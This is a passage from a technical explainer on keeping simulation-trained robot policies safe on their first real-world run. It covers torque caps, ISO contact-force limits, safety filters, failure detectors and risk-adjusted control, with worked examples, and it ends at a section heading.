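Before the first run, nobody knows p in the target environment. But p can't be more than 1, so a starting torque limit below D<sub>safe</sub> meets the requirement even if every step is unsafe. This holds however inaccurate the simulator is and however bad the policy is. In the simulated tests, D<sub>safe</sub> was 0.5 newton-metres and the starting limit was 0.1, so the bound on expected damage was a fifth of the tolerable level.

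It does need a sensible value of D<sub>safe</sub>. The constant α is how much damage a given torque can do, and Held and colleagues left measuring it outside the scope of their study. A team that picks 0.5 newton-metres without knowing α doesn't know how much damage it is accepting. The requirement also applies to the average step, so a robot that is unsafe all the time at 0.5 newton-metres counts the same as one that is unsafe on one step in six at 3 newton-metres, though a person within reach might well prefer the first.

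The arm can also do harm without tilting the cup. If it swings a level cup into somebody's face, it never breaks the constraint, so p stays at zero. The starting limit still covers this case if α is large enough to include such a blow, because that limit allows for damage on every step. The later limits don't cover it, because they rise when p is low.

### Raising the limit

After each batch of five episodes (1,000 steps, or 50 seconds of movement), the algorithm updates the policy and calculates a new torque limit. Setting the limit to D<sub>safe</sub>/p would be too generous, because p may rise in the next batch. The rule therefore includes two allowances:

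$$T=\frac{D_{\text{safe}}}{p+\Delta_1+\Delta_2}.$$

Δ<sub>1</sub> accounts for the change in the torque limit. The policy draws each torque at random from a bell curve, and the software cuts back any that exceed the limit. Raising the limit changes only the torques that the old limit would have cut back, so Δ<sub>1</sub> is the probability of drawing one of those. The algorithm counts all of these torques as potentially unsafe, even if the limit rises only slightly.

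Δ<sub>2</sub> allows for the policy update. The learning algorithm, trust region policy optimization, limits how much each update can change the policy. Held and colleagues set this limit at a KL divergence of 0.05, where KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Two bell curves of the same width with a KL divergence of 0.05 have centres 0.32 standard deviations apart and overlap by 87.4 percent. The other 12.6 percent is new behavior, all of which could be unsafe, so Δ<sub>2</sub> is 0.126.

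Suppose the cup tilted too far on 200 of the 1,000 steps, and 5 percent of the torques exceeded the old limit. Then p is 0.2, Δ<sub>1</sub> is 0.05, and the new limit is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.05 + 0.126), or 1.33 newton-metres. If the unsafety rate rises to 0.376 in the next batch, the bound on expected damage will be 0.5. Without the allowances of 0.05 and 0.126, the limit would have been 2.5 newton-metres, and the same rise would have raised the bound to 0.94.

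Held and colleagues allowed larger updates than in simulation training so that the policy would adapt quickly, but larger updates increase Δ<sub>2</sub>. With the KL cap of 0.01 that they used in simulation, Δ<sub>2</sub> would be only 0.056 and the new limit 1.63 newton-metres.

Both allowances also assume that the robot keeps visiting roughly the same positions as before. A few unfamiliar torques can carry the arm somewhere new, where the policy may be unsafe on many steps in a row. To keep the change in positions small, the limit may rise by no more than 5 percent per update. In the example, a limit of 0.5 newton-metres would rise to 0.525 instead of 1.33. At that pace, raising the limit from 0.1 to 3 newton-metres takes at least 70 updates, which is nearly an hour of movement.

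### Tests on simulated and real arms

Held and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated PR2 whose masses and damping were 10 to 100 times smaller than in training. They compared it with a torque limit fixed at 3 newton-metres, running each five times with different random seeds. Both policies were often unsafe at the start. With the fixed limit, the expected damage (p × T) was high in the early batches, because at 3 newton-metres it exceeds a D<sub>safe</sub> of 0.5 whenever the unsafety rate is above one in six. The adjustable limit kept the expected damage below D<sub>safe</sub> throughout.

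The researchers then removed Δ<sub>1</sub>, Δ<sub>2</sub> or both from the rule, and each version exceeded the damage limit. In further tests with four values of D<sub>safe</sub>, the full method also exceeded the limit in some runs. Held and colleagues attribute this to chance in small batches, and the method stayed within the limit when they used larger batches.

A limit fixed at just under 0.5 newton-metres would also have met the requirement for any policy, however long it ran. The low starting value protects the first run, and the rest of the method lets the robot become more useful without giving up that protection too soon.

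The real PR2 had much more friction than the simulated one, so a limit of 0.1 newton-metres would not have moved the arm. Held and colleagues therefore started with a limit of 1.8 newton-metres and increased all the policy's torques by 30 percent. They also halved the variance of its random choices to avoid unsafe actions, and set D<sub>safe</sub> to 1.3.

With those numbers, the worst-case protection no longer holds. If every step had been unsafe, the bound would have been 1.8, which is 38 percent over the limit of 1.3. The first batch met the requirement only if the unsafety rate was below 1.3/1.8, or about 0.72, and that rate depends on the policy. All three runs, with different random seeds, stayed within the limit, but nobody could have been sure of this beforehand. The rule also could not easily have lowered the torque limit. If p + Δ<sub>1</sub> had exceeded about 0.6, the formula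 would have set the next torque limit below 1.8 newton-metres, where friction might have held the arm still.

In a separate test that measured damage directly, the researchers filled the cup with almonds and counted how many fell out in 10,000 steps, or 8.3 minutes. Over five repetitions, the robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with the method and 18.2 with no torque limits, a statistically significant difference. The count covers as many steps as ten training batches, so it doesn't show how many almonds fell during the first batch.

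### When less force does more harm

All of this assumes that an unsafe robot does less damage at lower torque. That is reasonable for the cup. Held and colleagues also found that the arm had more trouble recovering from small errors at high torque, but other machines need force to stay safe.

A walking robot is the clearest case where a low torque limit may itself cause harm. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes experiments that multiplied a simulated character's torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Below a certain factor, the character could not learn to walk at all. The paper suggests starting with high limits and lowering them during training, whereas Held and colleagues started with low limits and raised them. Starting high is harmless in a simulator but could cause damage on a real robot, and starting low may guarantee a fall.

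Once a fall has begun, a robot can use its motors to soften the landing. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a learned policy to control falls of the Unitree G1, a humanoid that is 1.3 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms. The policy lowered the impact forces by turning the robot onto its side and cushioning the landing with an arm. *SafeFall* (2025) compared a learned policy with a "damping mode", in which the joints resist movement but do little to hold a position. In simulation, the learned policy turned the robot and stretched out an arm to absorb energy and shield the head and hands. It did better than damping whichever way the robot fell.

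Both studies measured harm to the robot. A bystander might be safer next to a humanoid that goes limp than next to one that flings out an arm, unless the limp robot falls on them. Cutting power to the H1 robots that thrashed while hanging from supports could not have made them fall, because the supports were already carrying their weight.

An arm that holds something heavy has the same problem as a walking robot. Holding a 2-kilogram load half a metre out from the shoulder takes about 10 newton-metres, so an arm limited to 3 newton-metres would sink or drop the load. After falling one metre, the load has about 20 joules of energy, about 65 times what the limiter in the handover study allowed the gripper. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial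 robot manufacturers, requires an arm to stay in a safe position when the power fails. It also lists gravity and stored energy as hazards. A torque cap therefore suits an arm best when springs or a separate controller carry its weight.

The torque limit in Held and colleagues' method applies in both directions, so it reduces the torque available for braking as much as the torque available for acceleration. For example, an arm with a moment of inertia of 1 kilogram metre squared, turning at 2 radians per second, stops after about 38 degrees with 3 newton-metres of braking torque, but after about 229 degrees with 0.5 newton-metres.

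The same force can also do very different amounts of harm depending on where it acts. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016), Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots gives the example of a "wimpy" robot that still needs proper guarding because it handles a knife. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) similarly compares a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy. The damage bound can account for such cases only through α, which a team would have to remeasure for each new tool.

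### How hard may a robot press on a person?

Held and colleagues did not say how much harm a given torque does. For industrial robots that work near people, safety standards partly fill this gap with limits based on pain. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), set limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body. ISO has since incorporated most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, the standard for complete robot workplaces. Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits did not change.

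Many of the limits come from a study at the University of Mainz in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they felt pain. The specification allows less force in sustained contact, such as when a hand is trapped against a table, than in a brief knock. The force on a hand, for example, may reach 280 newtons in the first half second but only 140 after that. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compared its measured collisions with these two limits. The specification allows no extra force for a brief knock to the face or skull.

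To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass m<sub>R</sub>, the body part has an effective mass m<sub>H</sub>, and the flesh is a spring of stiffness k. After they touch, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. The spring has then absorbed an energy of ½μv², where v is the speed of the impact and μ combines the two masses. A spring under force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

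$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}},\qquad \frac{1}{\mu}=\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}.$$

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's values for the face as a force limit of 65 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms. The specification's rule of thumb for a robot's effective mass is half the mass of the moving parts plus the full mass of the load, which gives 5.5 kilograms for a Franka Panda arm. With these values, the formula gives a speed limit of 0.15 metres per second.

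The next table combines these force limits with speeds that Zanella and colleagues calculated for the same arm without a gripper. The speeds are averages over many arm positions and directions of movement, and are based on a more exact estimate of the arm's effective mass. The trapped case assumes that the body part can't move, so the flesh absorbs all the robot's energy.

| Body part | Force limit, sustained contact | Speed limit if free to move | Speed limit if possibly trapped |
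|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 0.22 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 0.28 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 1.55 m/s | 0.76 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 2.21 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 1.54 m/s | 0.75 m/s |

A speed cap that is low enough for one kind of contact can be far too high for another. The limiter in the handover study let the gripper move at up to about 0.8 metres per second. By the formula above, and counting only the gripper's own mass, a blow at that speed would exert about 133 newtons on a hand free to move, which is within the limit of 280. It would exert about 212 newtons on a hand pressed flat against a table, where the limit is 140, and about 193 on a face, roughly three times the limit. The policy's behaviour, rather than the cap, kept the force on the volunteers below 10 newtons.

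A speed cap that works however badly the policy behaves has to assume the worst contact. Zanella and colleagues put this cap at 0.10 metres per second for the Panda, which is the limit for hitting a trapped face when calculated with the rule-of-thumb mass. That is about a twentieth of the speed allowed for a hand that is free to move. The robot could go faster if cameras could reliably show which body part was in the way and whether it could move, but then its safety would depend on the cameras. Zanella and colleagues also warn that the specification doesn't explicitly model the trapped case and so may underestimate the risk there.

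Some of the limits in the 2025 standards don't depend on the body part. One safety function holds a robot to a reduced speed of at most 0.25 metres per second. The standards also add a category, Class I, for arms that weigh no more than 10 kilograms, push with no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 0.25 metres per second. Their safety functions can meet a lower grade of reliability than those of other robots, which makes them cheaper to build. In the Panda calculation, 0.25 metres per second alone would be too fast for contact with the face, but 50 newtons is below every force limit in the table.

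These standards are useful for a learned policy because they put requirements on the limiter and not on the program that moves the arm. They also require someone to measure the contact forces. DGUV's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), a guideline from the German Social Accident Insurance, describes the procedure. The engineer sets a speed and a force threshold, lets the robot hit an instrument that imitates the stiffness of a hand or arm, and lowers the speed until every reading is within the limits. According to the guideline, many installations with wrongly set safety parameters exceed the limits unnecessarily.

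This test is a first run with an instrument in the person's place. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that engineers rely on experience to choose where to measure. With a fixed program, they can see where the arm might trap someone, but under a badly behaved policy the arm may hit people in places and positions that nobody thought to test.

The limits have other gaps. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that people began to feel pain below the specification's limits, although the most they could bear was above them and very few had even minor bruises. In ISO 10218-2, ISO (2025) says that only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and task, can be collaborative. Its example is a hot metal bolt, which is a harmful load even though it is smaller than a box of paper tissues. The standard covers workplaces with adult workers and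 excludes places open to the public, so it does not cover a household robot on its first run, perhaps near a child.

### Limiting the policy's share of control

A cap on force or speed restricts the whole robot. Another option is to have a conventional controller produce most of the motion and let the learned policy make only small corrections. In *Hybrid Residual Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Book Insertion* (2026), a conventional controller lines up a book with its slot and pushes it in, while a learned policy adjusts each movement. The software adds the adjustment to the controller's movement and clips the sum to a maximum movement per step.

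The same maximum applied in training and on the real arm, so the policy had already learned to work within it. A cap that engineers add only at deployment changes the environment, as do virtual walls that simulators leave out. Held and colleagues guarded against this by varying the torque limit during training and giving the network that limit as an input. Their bound would have held without this step, but the step helped the policy adapt faster.

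Limiting how far the policy can shift the arm in each step does not limit the total shift. Suppose the policy may shift the arm by 1 millimetre per step, 20 times a second, and the conventional controller keeps the arm 5 centimetres away from a person's hand. A policy that always pushed towards the hand would close that gap in two and a half seconds, unless the controller pushed back. The safe limit per step therefore depends on how well the conventional controller corrects errors that build up.

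Some methods begin with no learned correction. In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025), the last layer of the correcting network starts with its weights at zero, so the first policy is identical to a controller already certified as safe. The usual reason for starting near zero, given in *Residual MPC* (2025), is that an untrained network's random outputs could destabilize a working controller.

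That makes the first run as safe as the certified controller, but it suits a network that will learn in the target environment. A policy trained in a simulator has already learned something useful, which is lost if its output is set to zero. A team could instead multiply the correction by a small factor and raise the factor as results come in, much as Held and colleagues raised the torque limit and as test teams widen a machine's operating limits in stages. The team would need a rule for when to raise the factor, and the unsafety rate measured on the real robot is an obvious basis for one.

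*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) describes a method in which an existing baseline policy has much of the control early in training, and the learning policy gradually takes over until it runs alone. The baseline can limit the harm only while it shares control, so a cap on force or a safety filter would have to protect people after that.

Engineers can also limit the energy available to a learned policy. Zanella and colleagues describe "energy tanks", which track this energy in software. The controller starts with a fixed amount, each push uses some of it, and when the tank is empty the controller can add no more. In one study they cite, a reinforcement-learning agent completed its task within such an energy budget. The budget can apply both during and after learning. If it is too small, the robot may stop before it finishes, and if it is very large, it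 restricts nothing. Even a well-chosen budget can allow a dangerous jolt if the robot uses it all at once, so recent designs also limit power, the rate at which energy leaves the tank.

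## Can a safeguard overrule the policy before it does harm?

A safety filter is separate software that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces unsafe ones before they reach the motors. It intervenes only when something dangerous is about to happen, whereas a cap on force or energy restricts the robot all the time.

### A cart approaching a wall

Suppose a cart is driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and a policy sets its speed ten times a second. To build a filter, the designers work out the safe set, which contains every state from which the cart can still avoid the wall. The cart's stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A state is in the safe set if the wall is farther away than the stopping distance. The designers also need a fallback controller that keeps the cart safe when it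 starts from any state in the set. Here, the controller brakes as hard as it can.

At each step, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the filter allows the action, because full braking would still work a tenth of a second later. Otherwise it discards the action and switches to the fallback while there is still room to stop. Safety depends only on the filter's prediction and the brakes, however bad the policy is.

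With a friction coefficient of 0.6, the cart needs 34 centimetres to stop. Suppose the policy never slows down, and the filter first checks it 1 metre from the wall. The cart covers 20 centimetres per step, so the filter lets it approach to 80, 60 and then 40 centimetres. Another step would leave only 20, so the filter brakes until the cart stops, 6 centimetres from the wall.

On a wet floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the cart needs 68 centimetres to stop. A filter that still assumes a coefficient of 0.6 starts braking 40 centimetres from the wall, as before, and the cart hits the wall at 1.3 metres per second. Once braking begins, the filter's checks show that the cart is outside the safe set, but the brakes are already fully on.

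| Friction the filter assumes | Actual friction | Distance at which it brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 40 cm | Stops 6 cm from the wall |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 40 cm | Hits the wall at 1.3 m/s |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 80 cm | Stops 12 cm from the wall |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 80 cm | Stops 46 cm from the wall |

A pessimistic filter therefore costs this cart some floor space near the wall but does not slow it down in the open.

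### How engineers build the check

For most robots, the safe set can't be written as a one-line formula. Reachability analysis computes it by working backwards from failure. For each state on a grid, a program calculates whether the best possible control could avoid failure even under the worst disturbance the designers allow for. This finds the largest possible safe set, so the filter interferes as little as possible. But Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) note in *Gameplay Filters* that the method can't handle more than five or six variables. The cart has two variables, distance and speed, so a grid with 100 values of each has 10,000 points. With the same 100 values per variable, the grid for a four-legged robot with 36 variables would have 10<sup>72</sup> points.

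A control barrier function gives each state a score that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the filter limits how fast the score may fall. For the cart, the score could be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, which is 66 centimetres at the first check. Suppose the designers let the score fall by at most a quarter per step. Holding the speed at 2 metres per second would reduce it to 46 centimetres, a loss of 30 percent, so the cart has to slow slightly straight away. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed, which makes its corrections earlier and gentler than a sudden switch to full braking. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no general method for finding a suitable score.

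The Simplex architecture, a control software design from the 1990s, pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can verify. A rule switches control to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region where that controller is known to work. This region may be much smaller than the largest safe set, but safety depends on parts that people can inspect.

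For robots with many joints or cameras, researchers now usually learn the filter. *AnySafe* (2025) describes its two components, a value function that measures how close the robot is to an unavoidable failure and a fallback policy that steers away from failure. The filter can estimate the danger directly from the value function, or it can simulate the fallback taking over after the proposed action and allow the action only if the simulation ends without a failure. *ISAACS* (2022) uses the second method. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) notes that learning from data removes the need for an explicit model but gives up the guarantees.

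### When the filter and the policy share a simulator

All these checks depend on some prediction of what the robot will do next, and that prediction often comes from the simulator that trained the policy. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), for example, both the value function and the fallback policy are learned in a simulator. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the filter's model automatically from the training environment, so users don't have to write or look at it. This is convenient for preventing accidents during training, but on a first run somewhere else the filter would use the same wrong friction value as the policy. The filter in the table's second row would not help the wheeled robot that had learned to brake 40 centimetres from a person, because the filter also brakes at 40 centimetres.

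A filter still has two advantages over the policy it supervises. Its model only has to be right about what matters for safety, so the cart's filter can ignore how the cart picks up or delivers its load. The designers can also make the filter more pessimistic without retraining the policy, by lowering its friction value from 0.6 to 0.3. However, they have to know which number to change, and a learned filter may not contain a single number for friction.

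### Carrying a sense of danger into a new task

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues asked in *Learning to be Safe* (2020) whether a robot could learn what is dangerous in a setting where failure does little harm, then use that knowledge where failure would do more. Their method, SQRL, trains a "safety critic", a neural network that estimates the probability of a later failure if the robot takes a given action. In the new task, the policy suggests several actions, and the software discards any whose estimated probability is above a threshold. If none remain, it chooses the least risky of the suggested actions rather than switching to a separate fallback controller.

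Lowering the maximum failure probability made the agent more cautious, as intended. In a simulated task with a narrow bridge between two pits of lava, it crossed the bridge when the maximum was 0.2 and took the long way round when it was 0.05. Srinivasan and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had it learn to run at 0.4. While learning to run, it fell in about 5 percent of episodes, roughly a third of the rate without the critic. With the critic, a simulated hand that had to turn a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, but the added caution also made it worse at turning the cube.

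These rates cover the whole second learning phase, so they don't isolate the first episode. A more serious limitation is that the theory guarantees safety only if the critic is accurate and its training data cover the states and actions that come up in the new task. A robot in a new environment is likely to break the second condition, and the critic's estimates still describe the old environment. If the new floor is more slippery, the critic still estimates the probability of falling on the old one. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned the threshold before the transfer because tuning it on the target task would have been unsafe, and they left the problem of unfamiliar inputs to the critic for later work.

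### A backup policy and a laboratory stage

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren et al., 2022) added a backup policy and a stage between the simulator and the real world. The robot had to cross furnished rooms using an ordinary color camera. A performance policy steered the robot toward the goal, and the backup policy took over when a safety critic predicted that the robot would come too close to an obstacle.

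This critic predicts a distance instead of a probability. Leaving out discounting, and writing ℓ(s) for the distance from the nearest obstacle in state s, the closest approach after action a is

$$D(s,a)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a'} D(s',a')\Big\},$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. In words, the closest approach is either the distance now or the smallest distance still to come, whichever is less, assuming that the robot does its best to stay clear from the next step on. If the robot is 50 centimetres from a table but could not avoid passing within 8 centimetres of it after the proposed action, D is 8 centimetres. With a threshold of 10, the backup policy takes over.

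Hsu and colleagues' critic has an advantage over SQRL's because it learns more from near misses. SQRL's critic is trained on labels that record only whether the robot has failed, so passing a table at 1 centimetre gets the same label as passing it at a metre. Hsu and colleagues found that critics trained this way often detected danger only very close to an obstacle, when the robot had little room left to turn. Across five simulated test settings, their own critic reduced safety violations after training by 26 to 54 percent compared with earlier methods of this kind.

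In the first stage, the robot trained in 500 simulated rooms with randomly placed furniture. In the "Lab" stage, it continued training in more realistic rooms with the filter switched on. Hsu and colleagues meant this stage to be something like a test track for cars, but they simulated it too because the guarantee they wanted requires at least a few hundred rooms.

That guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a learned system can do on new cases than on the cases it trained on. It applies to a collection of policies from which the robot draws one at random. Let P<sub>0</sub> be the distribution over policies before the Lab stage and P the distribution after it. Let R<sub>lab</sub> be the success rate in N Lab rooms and R<sub>new</sub> the expected rate in new rooms of the same kind. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of Lab rooms,

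$$R_{\text{new}}\ \ge\ R_{\text{lab}}-\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The KL term measures how far the Lab stage has changed the policies. A large change could mean that they have memorised the Lab rooms, so it weakens the guarantee. With δ = 0.01 and 1,000 rooms, the formula subtracts at least 6.6 percentage points, and with 100 rooms at least 19.5. (Hsu and colleagues used a slightly tighter version.)

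In the realistic rooms, the bound guaranteed that at least 79.4 percent of runs would be collision-free, compared with 36.7 percent for the same approach without the filter. The share of collision-free runs in unseen simulated rooms was higher than the bound, as expected. But this guarantee still allows a collision in about one run in five, far too many for a heavy robot in a home.

The theorem also assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. It covers an unfamiliar arrangement of furniture, but not a camera or a set of legs that behaves differently from the simulated one. For evidence on real hardware, Hsu and colleagues tested a four-legged robot in ten indoor spaces, with three runs in each. They report that their method was safer than the alternatives and that the results were consistent with the bound, though ten rooms are too few to confirm a figure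 like 79 percent precisely.

Raising the clearance threshold from 5 to 10 centimetres increased success in the realistic simulated rooms from 67.8 to 78.6 percent, but raising it to 15 reduced success to 76.2 percent. In one run at 15 centimetres, the backup policy steered the robot away from its goal and towards a wall, apparently because the space near the goal looked too tight, and the robot failed to escape from the wall.

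### Imagining an opponent

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make the check account for the simulator's errors. They trained two policies against each other in simulation, one to keep a four-legged robot from falling and the other, an adversary, to make it fall by pushing its body with a force of up to 50 newtons. The pushes stood in for model errors as well as real shoves.

Both policies are deployed with the robot. Before accepting an action from the ordinary walking policy, the filter simulates taking that action and then handing control to the safety policy, with the adversary pushing the robot throughout. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance and only its feet touch the ground along the way, the action goes ahead. If not, the safety policy takes over. One simulation is enough, because a robot that can survive the worst adversary can survive the others too.

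The requirement to reach a stable stance matters because a filter that checked only for falls within the next few steps would approve a stumble that ended in a fall one step later. In simulation, the filter that required a stable stance prevented every fall, even when it checked only ten steps ahead. The version without that requirement sometimes did worse than no filter.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on a Ghost Robotics S40 without any training on the hardware. They tested it first while people tugged at the robot, then on rough ground that had not been included in training. They compared the filter with one that relied on a learned safety score and did not simulate the contest.

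| Controller | Runs without a fall (tugging) | Tugs withstood | Runs without a fall (rough ground) | Average time to goal on rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking policy alone | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 | 16.4 s |
| Filter with a learned score | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 | 33.5 s |
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 | 41.2 s |

With the gameplay filter, the weakest tug that brought the robot down was 52.7 newtons, just above the 50 the filter was designed for. The result on rough ground is more encouraging for a first run, because nobody had designed the filter for that terrain. If the filter made no difference there, a result this lopsided would occur only about 2 percent of the time. The filter did slow the robot, with successful runs taking two and a half times as long as those without a filter.

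On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, a walking policy fell in every run without the filter but stayed upright in 8 of 10 runs with it. The manufacturer's walking controller stayed upright in 7 of 10 runs without a filter. A filter can keep a poor policy from falling, though it may make little difference when the policy is already good.

In simulation, the filter kept the robot upright in 84 to 89 percent of trials with random pushes. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary to defeat the filter, the rate dropped to 3 percent, so random testing alone would have overstated its safety. The original adversary had evidently missed some of the worst pushes, which meant the filter could approve an action that led to a fall. They warn against relying on such a filter alone where failure would be catastrophic. A fixed cap on force would still limit the damage if the filter was wrong.

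In the same study, a safety policy trained with domain randomization, using random pushes, failed under a real tug of about 43 newtons from one direction, while one trained against an adversary withstood at least 100 newtons from every direction tested. Random training seldom includes the worst push because a robot can be pushed in so many ways.

### Longer tests on hardware

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* reports one of the longest hardware tests so far. A multi-fingered robot hand had to turn and move an object to a series of target positions without dropping it. The test covered 4,800 targets, in runs of 50, over 13.3 hours. The learned safety filter cut drops by 75 percent for a policy that received the object's state directly. Engineers can adjust the filter's caution at deployment without retraining it, but before the first run they have no real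 drops to guide the adjustment.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) deals more directly with a filter whose model is wrong. The filter relies on a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe next, and adapts using the errors in those predictions. In simulation and on hardware, this approach was safer than existing filters. It is a sensible answer to the shared-simulator problem, but the filter can correct itself only after some predictions have turned out wrong.

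### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

Other safeguards detect signs that the robot has left the conditions it trained in. A cautious planner, for instance, keeps several models of how the environment might behave and chooses a plan with acceptable results even in the bad cases. Suppose the cart's three models have friction coefficients of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6. Braking at 50 centimetres works at 0.45 and 0.6, where the cart stops in 45 and 34 centimetres, but fails at 0.3. The planner therefore chooses to brake at 80, which works in all three models. It uses disagreement between models as the robot moves, whereas SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators as a penalty during training.

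A failure detector raises an alarm when the robot's observations look wrong, and a fallback or a person then takes over. Its quality depends on its miss rate, which is the share of real failures it doesn't flag, and its false-alarm rate, which is how often it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. Hsu and colleagues criticise detectors that learn what counts as unfamiliar purely from data, because they can need a great deal of it and may not work in new kinds of environment, where a policy on its first run most needs them.

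How much a detector can do in the first seconds depends on how the new setting differs from training. It can compare the first camera image with the training images before the robot moves, so it may detect bad lighting or a missing sensor immediately. It can detect a difference in physics only when the robot does something that depends on it, so it can't detect a wet floor until the cart brakes.

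A short test can provide that evidence earlier. Suppose the cart brakes at 4 metres per second squared for a fifth of a second while the wall is still far away. Its speed drops from 2 to 1.2 metres per second on the dry floor, but only to 1.4 on the wet floor, because the wheels slip. This difference reveals the danger at little risk. However, the team has to think of the test beforehand, and a brake test won't reveal a weak gripper.

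Noise makes early detection harder still. If a detector gives a false alarm on 1 percent of steps, at ten steps a second, it will interrupt the robot about every ten seconds. Requiring three alarms in a row reduces that to about one interruption in 28 hours, if the errors are independent. But if the detector raises an alarm on half of the steps in dangerous conditions, it takes 14 steps on average to get three in a row, and at 2 metres per second the cart travels 2.8 metres in that time.

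### Setting the level of risk during the run

Han and Feng's policy starts cautiously and relaxes as evidence comes in, rather than waiting for an alarm. Its extra input is a short list of numbers describing the environment, which a neural network estimates from the robot's experience so far. Another network predicts the whole range of future costs for each action. A risk level η between 0 and 1 sets how much of that range the software averages. At η = 0 it averages the whole range, and at η = 0.8 only the worst fifth.

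Suppose the predicted costs of an action are 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 15, 30 and 50, all equally likely, and the limit is 20. At η = 0, the software averages all ten costs and gets 14, so the action passes. At η = 0.5, it averages only the worst half and gets 24, so the action fails. The software then looks for a nearby action with a lower cost in the bad cases. This safeguard works at run time and never changes the policy's weights.

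In a simulated navigation task, the cost stayed below the limit from the start of deployment, and η fell to about 0.25 as data accumulated. When Han and Feng removed the adjustable risk level and started from the average, the cost exceeded the limit at first and fell later. Learning about the environment improved both versions, but only the initial caution protected the early episodes.

Unlike the experiment, the guarantee does not cover the start of the run. Han and Feng prove that a safe risk level exists once the robot has collected more than some minimum number of observations, provided the real environment lies within the range of the training simulators. Before the first observation, the software has only a generic guess about the environment and a starting value of η calculated in simulation. That calculation uses the median over simulated environments, so in about half of them the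 estimate of the environment would be worse than the calculation assumes.

The correction is also only partial. At a risk level of 0.5, the robot carries out an action halfway between the policy's original choice and the corrected one, which may fail the check that the corrected action passed. Each test environment also stayed the same throughout, and Han and Feng suggest that sudden changes, such as driving from dry road onto ice, would need a separate detector.

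### When stopping is dangerous

How well a filter or detector works depends on what happens after it intervenes. Full braking brings the cart to a state where it can remain indefinitely. A walking robot has to reach such a state first, and trying too hard to get there can make it fall. Some of the safety policies that Nguyen and colleagues trained as comparisons, including one rewarded only for avoiding failure, overreacted and flipped the robot over before anyone had pulled on it. The successful policies brought the robot to a stable stance, where it could switch to holding a fixed pose.

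Hsu and colleagues' backup policy could not stop the robot, because the slowest forward speed it could command was 0.2 metres per second. It could only steer, so a robot that had entered a tight corner had to keep moving. Handing control to a human operator takes time, and something still has to keep the machine safe until the operator takes over.

Whether stopping is worthwhile depends on how often the alarm is right. Suppose an automated car's policy would cause an accident on 1 trip in 1,000, and a detector catches 90 percent of those trips but also stops the car on 5 percent of the others. Over 1,000 trips, the detector prevents 0.9 accidents on average and stops the car about 51 times. If 2 percent of sudden stops cause an equally bad accident, the stops cause about one accident, slightly more than they prevent. If the car is instead in a new city where the policy would cause an accident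 on 1 trip in 10, the same detector prevents 90 accidents in 1,000 trips, and its 135 stops cause fewer than 3. The detector is far more useful on the first run than later, but before the first run nobody knows which accident rate applies.

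## Can a policy be shown safe before it is ever run?

A team can sometimes estimate how often a new policy will fail before running it, using the records of a different policy. Suppose a delivery cart has worked in a warehouse for months under a baseline policy, meaning one that already operates safely in the target environment. The team has trained a replacement, the candidate policy, in simulation but has never run it in the warehouse. Off-policy evaluation estimates the candidate's expected cost from the baseline's records.

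### Reweighting the baseline's records

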